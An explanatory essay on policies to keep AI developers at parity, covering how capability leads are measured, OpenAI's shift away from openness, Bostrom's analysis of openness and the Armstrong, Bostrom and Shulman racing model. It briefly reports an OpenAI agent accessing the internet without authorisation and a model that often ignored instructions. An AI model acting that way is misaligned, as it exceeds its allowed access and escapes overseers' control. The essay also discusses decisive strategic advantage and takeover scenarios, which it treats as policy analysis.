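# Policies to Keep Several AI Developers at Comparable Levels: Shared Advances, Equal Computing Power and Open Models

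## What it means for several AI systems to arise at the same time

A handful of organisations build the most capable artificial intelligence models. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are at or near the top, while Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and several Chinese companies are some months behind. A *frontier developer* is an organisation whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The *lead*, or *gap*, is how far one developer is ahead of another.

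Leads in AI have so far worked much like leads in other industries, bringing customers and revenue until a rival catches up. Some researchers expect this to change as AI systems take over more of the work of science, software and war. A company or state with a far stronger system than anyone else's might use it to build an even stronger one, and end up able to ignore competitors, courts and governments. This raises the questions of whether anyone could still check a developer that far ahead and, if not, whether policy should prevent such a lead.

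The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The alternative is a *multipolar outcome*, in which several actors with advanced AI hold comparable power. People who prefer the multipolar outcome usually want *parity* among developers on the way there. Parity can mean similar capabilities or similar resources, and one doesn't guarantee the other, since a developer with less computing power sometimes has the better model.

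In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin described the advantages of having many powerful AIs and of having a single central project. If every country, and perhaps every company and person, has its own powerful AI, no single actor can take over. A single project leaves someone able to switch the AI off, and it removes *race dynamics*, the pressure on rivals to cut safety work in order to be first. Buterin thought the world of many AIs was clearly better by the standards of any political theory from before superintelligence, but that it might easily be unstable because one AI could pull away from the rest. Whether that happens depends on what the lead consists of and how fast everyone is advancing.

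### What goes into a model

An AI model of the current kind is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, that training sets. A computer feeds the model text, compares the model's guess about what comes next with what does come next, adjusts every weight slightly to improve the guess, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics and code, which produces the "reasoning models" that have led the field since late 2024. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the trained model, so a closed developer guards its weights and sells access. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, and an *open-source* model also comes with the code and the information about data that others need to rebuild it.

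*Compute*, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, is the input that outsiders can estimate best. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Only part of a developer's compute goes into training the models it sells. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that OpenAI put about half of its 2025 compute spending into research and development. Much of the rest went to answering customers' queries.

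*Algorithmic progress* means better methods and data that yield more capability from the same compute. It is much harder to see from outside, and a rival that learns of a method can often use it at once. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers," according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Followers can also copy part of a leader's capability without access to its weights through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

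Staff matter partly because researchers take their knowledge of methods with them when they change jobs. In 2025, Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages and paid $15 billion in a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

AI developers have recently added AI itself to these inputs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of its coding agents, working alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The company stresses that humans remain central to the work. But if those answers are roughly right, a good enough model is worth a large share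 of a laboratory's compute or staff, and the developer with the best model has more of this input than anyone else.

### Measuring a lead in months

A single test is a poor way to compare AI models, because the best ones soon score near the maximum. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). The scale has no natural zero, so the gap between 150 and 160 can't be expressed as a percentage improvement. Time is easier to interpret, and a lead is usually given as the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level.

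There are two ways to convert a gap in scores into a lag in months. The first is to divide the gap by the rate at which the highest score has been rising, which according to Epoch AI is about 14 points a year since September 2024. The second is to look up when the leaders first reached the follower's present score. In August 2026, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1, against 162.5 for the best model then in the index. The first method puts it 4.6 months behind. The second puts it a little over five months behind, because OpenAI had passed 157.1 in early March with GPT-5.4 Pro. The two results are close here, but they can differ more when progress is uneven.

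Both are incomplete because the index covers only models that outsiders can test. Developers keep stronger models in-house for a while, and a gap between public models partly reflects who chose to release early. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could look like a steady trend with one jump, and that the speed-up at Anthropic becomes clear only when unreleased models are counted. A rival or regulator who watches public scores could therefore fail to notice when one developer starts to pull ahead.

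### When a small lead stays small

If two developers improve at the same steady percentage rate, the leader's advantage stays constant as a ratio. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest measurement, reports that the time horizons of leading models double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. If the follower is 3.6 months behind, its horizon is half the leader's today and will still be half next year. With a lag of L months and a doubling time of D months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. For D = 3.6, a lag of one month gives a factor of 1.2, six months gives 3.2, and a year gives 10.

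However, the same lead in months matters more when the whole field speeds up. If doubling took seven months, a six-month lag would mean a factor of only 1.8.

Now let capability feed back into growth. Better AI does better AI research, so suppose that the percentage growth rate is itself proportional to capability. Capability then follows a curve of the form 1/(T − t), where t is time and T is a fixed date. Give the leader 1/(10 − t) and the follower 1/(11 − t). The follower is exactly one unit of time behind throughout, but the ratio between them is (11 − t)/(10 − t), and that behaves very differently:

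| Time t | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 |

The lead looks negligible for most of the period and becomes overwhelming only at the end, so the small gap in the first half of the table did not mean the two would stay level.

Buterin made this point in the same interview. He said exponential growth preserves the ratios of power between AIs, but if growth is faster than exponential, "the ratio of the lead actually starts increasing." His worst case was a sudden advance, such as an algorithmic discovery or a hundredfold gain in compute, that a developer could immediately use to look for all the other advances. He doubted that developers would stay close to one another in such a world. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes runaway AI research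 and the automation of human labour as the two main drivers of power concentration, meaning control by a small group that nobody can check.

The formula cannot hold until t = 10, when the leader's capability would be infinite, because chips, electricity or time for experiments must run short before then. Suppose that progress stops for everyone at a capability of 10. The leader gets there at t = 9.9 and the follower at t = 10.9, after which they are equal again. The leader has had a large advantage for one unit of time, which was decisive if the leader could use it to do something the follower could not later undo. A month may be too short to build an army but long enough to break into a rival's data centres.

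The dispute is therefore about which curve describes AI research, and the evidence is mixed. The frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year after them, but a one-off change of method could explain the increase. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that the speed-up may be smaller on tasks where correctness is hard to check. Whether a lead widens depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the most direct evidence on this is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, with some caution, to AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's redactions make these findings hard for outsiders to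 examine.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam disputes this measure. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, he finds that the real tasks AI can finish are far shorter, and are lengthening more slowly, than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. OpenAI's own data partly support him. The best public models METR has tested have a horizon of up to 27 hours on its tasks, but in October OpenAI's agents failed on more than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If benchmark scores overstate useful work, a twofold lead on a benchmark is a smaller advantage in the laboratory, and the feedback is also weaker.

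The feedback is also weaker than the formula implies when a developer sells its best model, because competitors can use the model in their own research. The two curves diverge as the table describes only to the extent that the leader keeps its best system to itself or runs it on far more compute than its customers can afford.

### How close the leaders are in late 2026

The table below shows the best scores of five large closed developers on Epoch's index at 1 September 2026, their lag, calculated at 14 points a year, and Epoch's estimates of their compute at the end of 2025. The xAI compute figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter whose figures are more tentative than Epoch's usual data. Ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

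| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind | Compute, millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |

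Anthropic and OpenAI were level within the index's margin of error, which is about three points either way for each score. The others were roughly five or six months behind. A single strong release could close much of that gap or widen it just as quickly. Google's position in particular is out of date, because the table predates Gemini 4.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both advanced a good deal since September and remain roughly level at the top. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's September trend line would not have reached 174 until about April 2027. Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models and four others real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met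 the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Leads have been longer than this. On Epoch's index, no model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so by a fraction of a point in February 2024. OpenAI also set ten of the thirteen records between the arrival of reasoning models and September 2026, while Google set two and Anthropic one, but its rivals repeatedly caught up within months. Meta was 14 points below the frontier in April 2025 and, after its year of heavy spending, 7 points below it in August 2026.

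The developers' scores do not closely follow their compute. Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and matched OpenAI on capability the following summer. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but trailed it by half a year. Some of this may be error in the estimates. Epoch has to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else, and its power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo by OpenAI, a competitor. But the mismatch is large enough to suggest that methods, data and staff can make up for a moderate shortage of chips, and that equal compute would not by itself produce equally capable models.

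No law or treaty was designed to make these companies equal. They are close partly because owners of compute sell it to competing developers. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which runs a rival laboratory, and OpenAI has signed with Google too. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The other reason is that investors have financed the follower whenever its revenue looked likely to catch up. Anthropic had a little over half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024, on Epoch's estimates, and the third-party forecasts that Epoch cites put the two companies at 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity each by the end of 2026.

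Even if OpenAI and Anthropic stay level with each other, the same market may be widening their lead over everyone else. Epoch estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In Epoch's illustration, two companies that together start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total would hold about four fifths of it within five years.

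### Three levers

Policies to protect or extend parity among AI developers would share advances, even out computing power or support open models. *Mandated sharing* would legally require a leader to give rivals or the public its methods, data or models. It could keep a secret breakthrough from becoming a commanding lead, but it could also weaken the incentive to make breakthroughs and give dangerous ones to careless people. Evening out compute, by supplying developers who have little or limiting those who have most, could keep followers close to the leader even when AI does much of the research, though it may also add competitors or give great power to whoever enforces the limit. Support for open-weight models, the best of which trail the best closed ones by some months, could give everyone a capable system that no company can switch off, but nobody can recall the weights once criminals or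 hostile states have downloaded them.

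## OpenAI's founding promise of openness and Bostrom's analysis

OpenAI, now one of the two leading closed developers, began as a non-profit laboratory that planned to give its research away. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, including code, and would share any patents with the world.

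The founders also qualified their statement with the word "safely." In the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day, they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely," and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The phrase on OpenAI's website now ends at "as possible," so the founders promised slightly less than the current page suggests.

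### Why many AIs might be safer than one

Musk and Altman gave their reasons in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander excerpted days later in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk thought that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence eventually and said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil," Altman said that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he thought many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said that nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

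This works only if the AIs are roughly equal in capability, most of their owners mean well, and defence is about as easy as attack. The owners must also be able to control their AIs, which Altman assumes in his answer.

The founders wanted to check Google, the leader in AI, which had bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' messages, includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that it would be good for someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. The founders could reduce Google's lead by giving their methods to everyone or by building a strong rival, which wouldn't need to publish anything.

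### Alexander's objection and the replies

Alexander compared OpenAI's plan to sending every household instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb that destroys the hemisphere if anyone assembles it wrongly. He thought the founders were worrying about the wrong kind of person. In his example, Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first and wins any fair race by skipping the tests. Alexander had hoped for an unfair race, in which the best researchers all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download and run it while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace.

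How much this matters depends on whether there will be a *hard takeoff*, a jump from AI well below human level to AI far above it in a very short time. It also depends on how hard it is to solve the *control problem*, the problem of making an AI do what its designers intend. In a hard takeoff, a balance among many AIs has no time to form. If control is difficult, the owners can't use their AIs to restrain anyone.

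Alexander also doubted that openness would help much if progress was slow and AI was easy to control, because a government could see a company gathering power and regulate it or break it up. Someone with an AI could defeat the government only by becoming powerful before it could respond, which again requires a hard takeoff. If AI were still controllable in a hard takeoff, Dr. Evil would be a real danger, and publishing would give him the technology.

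The weakest step is the reliance on government. The state may itself gain too much power, or it may notice too late that a small lead is widening. Alexander was willing to accept some of this risk. He preferred constitutional government to rule by Google, but he thought the difference mattered little compared with human extinction.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered him in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard (2016) argued that a hard takeoff was unlikely, because the first human-level AI would already use enormous computing resources fairly efficiently and would have to gain further knowledge by interacting with the world. He concluded that governments could detect and stop a secret project if the public demanded it. Hibbard didn't expect many equal AIs either. He thought a few large systems would earn money, use it to become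 more intelligent and pull ahead. For him, the purpose of openness was to let the public see what the owners of those systems were doing. He also asked how anyone would know whether Dr. Good's intentions were good.

His point about resources has remained true of frontier development, but it is less reassuring about released models, because running a finished model takes far less compute than training it.

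OpenAI's founders had already conceded most of the objection in private. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone sent Alexander's post to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within the hour that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup."

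### Bostrom on what openness does

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, wrote that he knew of no earlier academic work directly on that subject. By openness he usually means promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. But a developer can also be open, to varying degrees, about its data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, so he treats openness as a set of separate dimensions.

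The short-term case for openness is that sharing an algorithm lets more people benefit at almost no cost, because one person's use leaves no less of it for others. Bostrom expected the gain to be small because so much AI research was already public.

Over a longer period, the effect of openness depends on research budgets. Publishing an idea lets competitors use it, so the firm that paid for it earns less from it and has less reason to fund another. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have defended some monopoly profit on this ground. Bostrom lists several incentives to do research that would remain even if firms published their ideas. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a temporary lead. Firms that do their own research also find it easier to keep up with other people's. A firm may own something that the idea makes more valuable, such as ore deposits that a new mining technique makes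 accessible. Able researchers want to publish because it raises their market value, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better people. Open research also avoids duplicated work and haggling over patents.

Bostrom can't say which effects would outweigh the others when a law or norm pushes all developers towards openness. He is more optimistic about a single laboratory that opens up by choice, because its rivals keep their profits and their reasons to invest. But he also cites a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which philanthropic research can crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls. OpenAI's promise was voluntary, so the company's history is poor evidence about how a legal duty to share would affect research spending.

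For the long term, Bostrom considers the control problem and what he calls the *political problem*, which is how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good. He gives little weight to openness bringing advanced AI sooner, because he expects it to speed up development only modestly. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, so an earlier arrival could matter a great deal to people now alive, but it would also leave less time for safety work.

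Bostrom gives much more weight to the last stage of the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them will be near the front. A developer with a narrow lead cannot pause without losing it. Bostrom's example is a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test and that nobody can build until the rest of the AI works. A developer with a narrow lead also can't accept a mechanism that makes its AI a hundred times slower. And the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being that careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 19% with two competitors and 88% with twenty.

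The race has become close without much openness. On Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, three rivals with closed models would have passed Anthropic if it had stopped for six months while they kept their pace. More openness would mainly add competitors to a race in which the leader already couldn't pause for long without losing its lead.

Short pauses do still happen. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reported that OpenAI partially suspended training of its most advanced tools that September after one of its agents accessed the internet without authorisation. OpenAI also dropped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that frequently ignored instructions. It did both during a price war with Anthropic, which had overtaken it in revenue. But it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, a much shorter delay than the one in Bostrom's example.

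### Bostrom on monopoly and on many AIs

Bostrom partly agreed with OpenAI's founders about monopoly. In the 2017 journal version, he accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of advanced AI. Who gains influence instead depends on what is scarce. If compute is scarce, influence goes to those who can buy or control it, which favours existing governments and those who are already wealthy. If compute is plentiful and everyone lacks one final idea, openness could help a small group win, because the group could add that idea to all the published work. Under secrecy, it would have had to discover everything itself.

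Bostrom also thought that a world of many independent powers has its own dangers. He uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be democratic. Some future technology might make attack much easier than defence, such as a cheap engineered microorganism that nobody can stop. With many independent actors, someone would eventually release it, by accident or on purpose. A singleton could prevent this, and openness makes a singleton less likely.

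Bostrom argues that having many AIs might not keep a bad one in check, because all of them may fail to serve human interests. Competition among modern humans did nothing for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Openness could also make the AIs more alike, because laboratories would build on the same code and might copy the same flaw. If a balance among AIs did help, a single developer could arrange it more reliably by building several AIs of equal strength.

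The founders' argument looks strongest if different developers give their AIs different goals, no coalition can seize control, and the AIs compete for human customers as companies do. Bostrom doubts that this could last without a state strong enough to police the AIs, which would mean the founders' argument also depends on a powerful central authority.

Openness also lets outsiders take part, which Bostrom counts in its favour. Developers can more easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe than about whether it is capable, because capability tests give clearer feedback. Outside researchers may correct this bias, and they have less commercial reason to work on capability. Openness can also show rivals that they will share in the benefits even if they lose the race, which gives them less reason to rush.

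Because the effects differ so much, Bostrom judges each form of openness separately:

| Openness about | Main benefit | Main cost | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, algorithms and science | Wider use, less risk of monopoly | Tighter race near the end | Good early on, doubtful later |
| Safety methods and risks | Outsiders can help and correct bias | May reveal other technical secrets | Clearly good if little else leaks |
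| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Trust and outside supervision | Little | Generally good |

Bostrom did not assess data separately. In August 2016, Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, did so in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016). She argued that papers and data are more useful to research than code, and less dangerous because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them. She suggested that a developer could publish the code that defines its AI's goals and withhold the code that makes the AI good at achieving them. Neither she nor Bostrom treated weights as a separate category.

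Bostrom saw a flaw in publishing while AI is weak and stopping when it becomes dangerous, a plan that the table's two judgements about code and science can suggest. The main long-term reason for openness is to prevent a monopoly on advanced AI, and a laboratory does nothing to prevent one if it can stop publishing at the critical moment. A reversible policy, he wrote, "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the benefits of advanced AI.

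### What OpenAI did

According to OpenAI (2024), the founders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for compute. They had announced commitments of $1 billion, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. Musk left in early 2018 after failing to get control of a planned for-profit company. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* recounts that in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary whose investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and that Microsoft initially put in $1 billion.

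In 2018, between these two events, OpenAI published a Charter. OpenAI's goal was now artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said that it published most of its research, but that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns while sharing more safety research. This policy is close to Bostrom's scheme, and it made public a version of what Sutskever had written privately.

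The Charter also made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause gives up parity to reduce racing, since two close rivals would become one project. It leaves OpenAI to decide whether the other project shares its values and how likely it is to succeed, and to negotiate the terms case by case.

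Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is the obvious candidate. It presents itself as a safety-focused company and is at least level with OpenAI, but the two have kept competing. OpenAI could reply that neither company has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, or that Anthropic doesn't share its values. The clause gives no one else the power to contest either claim.

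OpenAI first withheld a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a system that wrote fluent text. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce disinformation and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full weights in November. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 without publishing the weights. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety.

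An email that surfaced in Musk's lawsuit suggests that a leading developer could also use open models to hold back competitors. In the October 2022 email, reproduced by Willison (2026), Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. He expected the release to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it harder for new efforts to get funding. GPT-3 was then more than two years old. A leader loses little by giving away an old model, and doing so can deprive a smaller developer of the income it would need to catch up. OpenAI released no such model at the time.

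OpenAI returned to open models after the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong ones. Early in 2025 Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, according to Fortune (2025). In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. Fortune noted that OpenAI still kept the training data and methods behind its most advanced models secret, and the company launched the closed GPT-5 the same month.

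In 2026 OpenAI described its aim in almost the same words as in 2015. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that either a few companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wanted to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible." But he now meant easy access to OpenAI's products, supported by enough compute. The principles don't repeat the promise to stop competing and assist another project. Altman expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also called the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced.

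That August, Altman said on a podcast that it would be "very, very bad" if one company or government controlled AI, News Anyway reported. OpenAI had just signed an industry letter against restrictions on open weights, but it still kept its own best models closed. Customers who rent a model can use it, but they can't inspect it or keep it if the company withdraws access. Renting therefore spreads the benefits of AI without giving anyone an independent check on OpenAI, and such a check was the point of Altman's answer to Levy.

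### Why the promise gave way

OpenAI has explained the change in different ways. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said that the company's original thinking about openness had been wrong. A year later, in its dispute with Musk, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email as proof that the mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI. The emails support the later account as far as the founders' private views go, but Altman had publicly told Levy that everything the group developed would be available to everyone.

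Safety and commercial motives would both lead a developer to close as its models improve, so one company's history can't fully distinguish them. In favour of the safety explanation, Sutskever proposed closing before OpenAI had anything worth protecting, and the Charter announced the change in advance. The commercial explanation fits the details better. The 2022 email describes an open release as a way to hold back competitors, and the 2025 release came after a rival's open models had become popular. OpenAI was also most open when it was a new laboratory competing with Google for researchers, and least open while it led.

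Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without a ruling on whether the company had broken its founding commitments. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI denied ever promising to remain a non-profit, and the judge adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue, but OpenAI moved away from openness in small steps over a much longer period, each with a plausible reason.

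Bostrom's paper lists some arrangements that are harder to abandon than a statement of principles, including joint research ventures and cross-holdings of stock between developers. If a company owns part of its rival, it profits when the rival wins, even if the rival has stopped publishing. OpenAI's founding statement gave other developers nothing comparable. They kept the papers, code and weights that OpenAI had already released but had no claim on its later models.

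## A model of a race between close rivals

Three years before his paper on openness, Bostrom helped to express the worry about narrow leads mathematically. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful rational teams would be if each wanted to build the first very powerful AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Much of the later formal work on AI races extends the model or changes one of its assumptions.

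### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete. Each draws a capability c at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The outcome then depends only on that team's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

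A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, sets how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That rarely turns a weak team into a winner if capabilities run from 0 to 5, but if they run only from 0 to 0.2, almost any team can win by being the most careless. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

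### Why a narrow lead makes the leader careless

Suppose that every team knows everyone's capability. Let D be the lead, meaning the leader's capability minus the runner-up's, and suppose that the leader has chosen safety level s. The runner-up can stand back and let the leader win. All then goes well with probability s, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, so standing back is worth (1 − e)s. Alternatively, the runner-up can cut its own safety to just below s − D, which makes up for its lower capability. It then wins, and the win is worth s − D. So the runner-up stands back only if

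s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. When D is smaller than e, the runner-up's equilibrium safety level is exactly D below the leader's. Their scores are then equal. Ties go to the leader, but it would lose if it took any more care.

If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the formula gives s = 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, the runner-up would get 0.15 by standing back and almost 0.2 by cutting its own safety enough to win, so it would cut its safety. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe, because the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.5 to win, and standing back is already worth 0.5 to it.

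In this case, teams in third place or lower do not influence the leader. Adding teams increases the danger only because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two. With n teams the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so if capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. A team that knows no capabilities chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), also capped at 1, so stronger teams are more careful. The table applies the formulas to three sets of numbers. Each cell gives the average chance of disaster with two teams and then with five.

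| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 1, e = 0.1 | µ = 5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0%, 60% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Only its own | 56%, 72% | 39%, 40% | 3%, 1% |
| Everyone's | 42%, 67% | 10%, 22% | 10%, 22% |

The risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting a corner would change the result. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk can be higher or lower than when all capabilities are public. Only weak teams then take large risks, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. This rarely happens when µ is large, and it is even rarer with more teams, which is why the risk falls from 3% to 1% in the last column. When all capabilities are public, the risk comes from teams being close in capability, and adding teams always increases it.

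"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described AI research as close to the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would achieve it. Developers now publish benchmark scores within days of a release and know their own unreleased models, so they are somewhere between the case in which each team knows only its own capability and the case in which every team knows everyone's.

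### Sharing can shrink the lead and the enmity together

When capabilities are public, safety depends on the ratio of D to e. Parity policies shrink D, which by itself makes the leader less careful. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging into joint projects. They don't work out what happens when one policy reduces both D and enmity. What follows is an inference from their formula.

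With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2. If the developers agreed to share the gains and this cut enmity to 0.1, the same lead would be enough for complete safety. If sharing also halved the lead to 0.05, safety would be 0.5, still much better than 0.2. In general, the leader becomes more careful whenever enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead does.

Policies differ in whether they reduce the lead, enmity between developers, or both. Giving compute to the second-placed developer reduces the lead but has no obvious effect on enmity. A promise to share the winner's profits reduces enmity but doesn't change the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study such promises. Forcing the leader to share its methods reduces the lead, but it reduces enmity only if the follower expects the sharing to continue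 after a developer wins.

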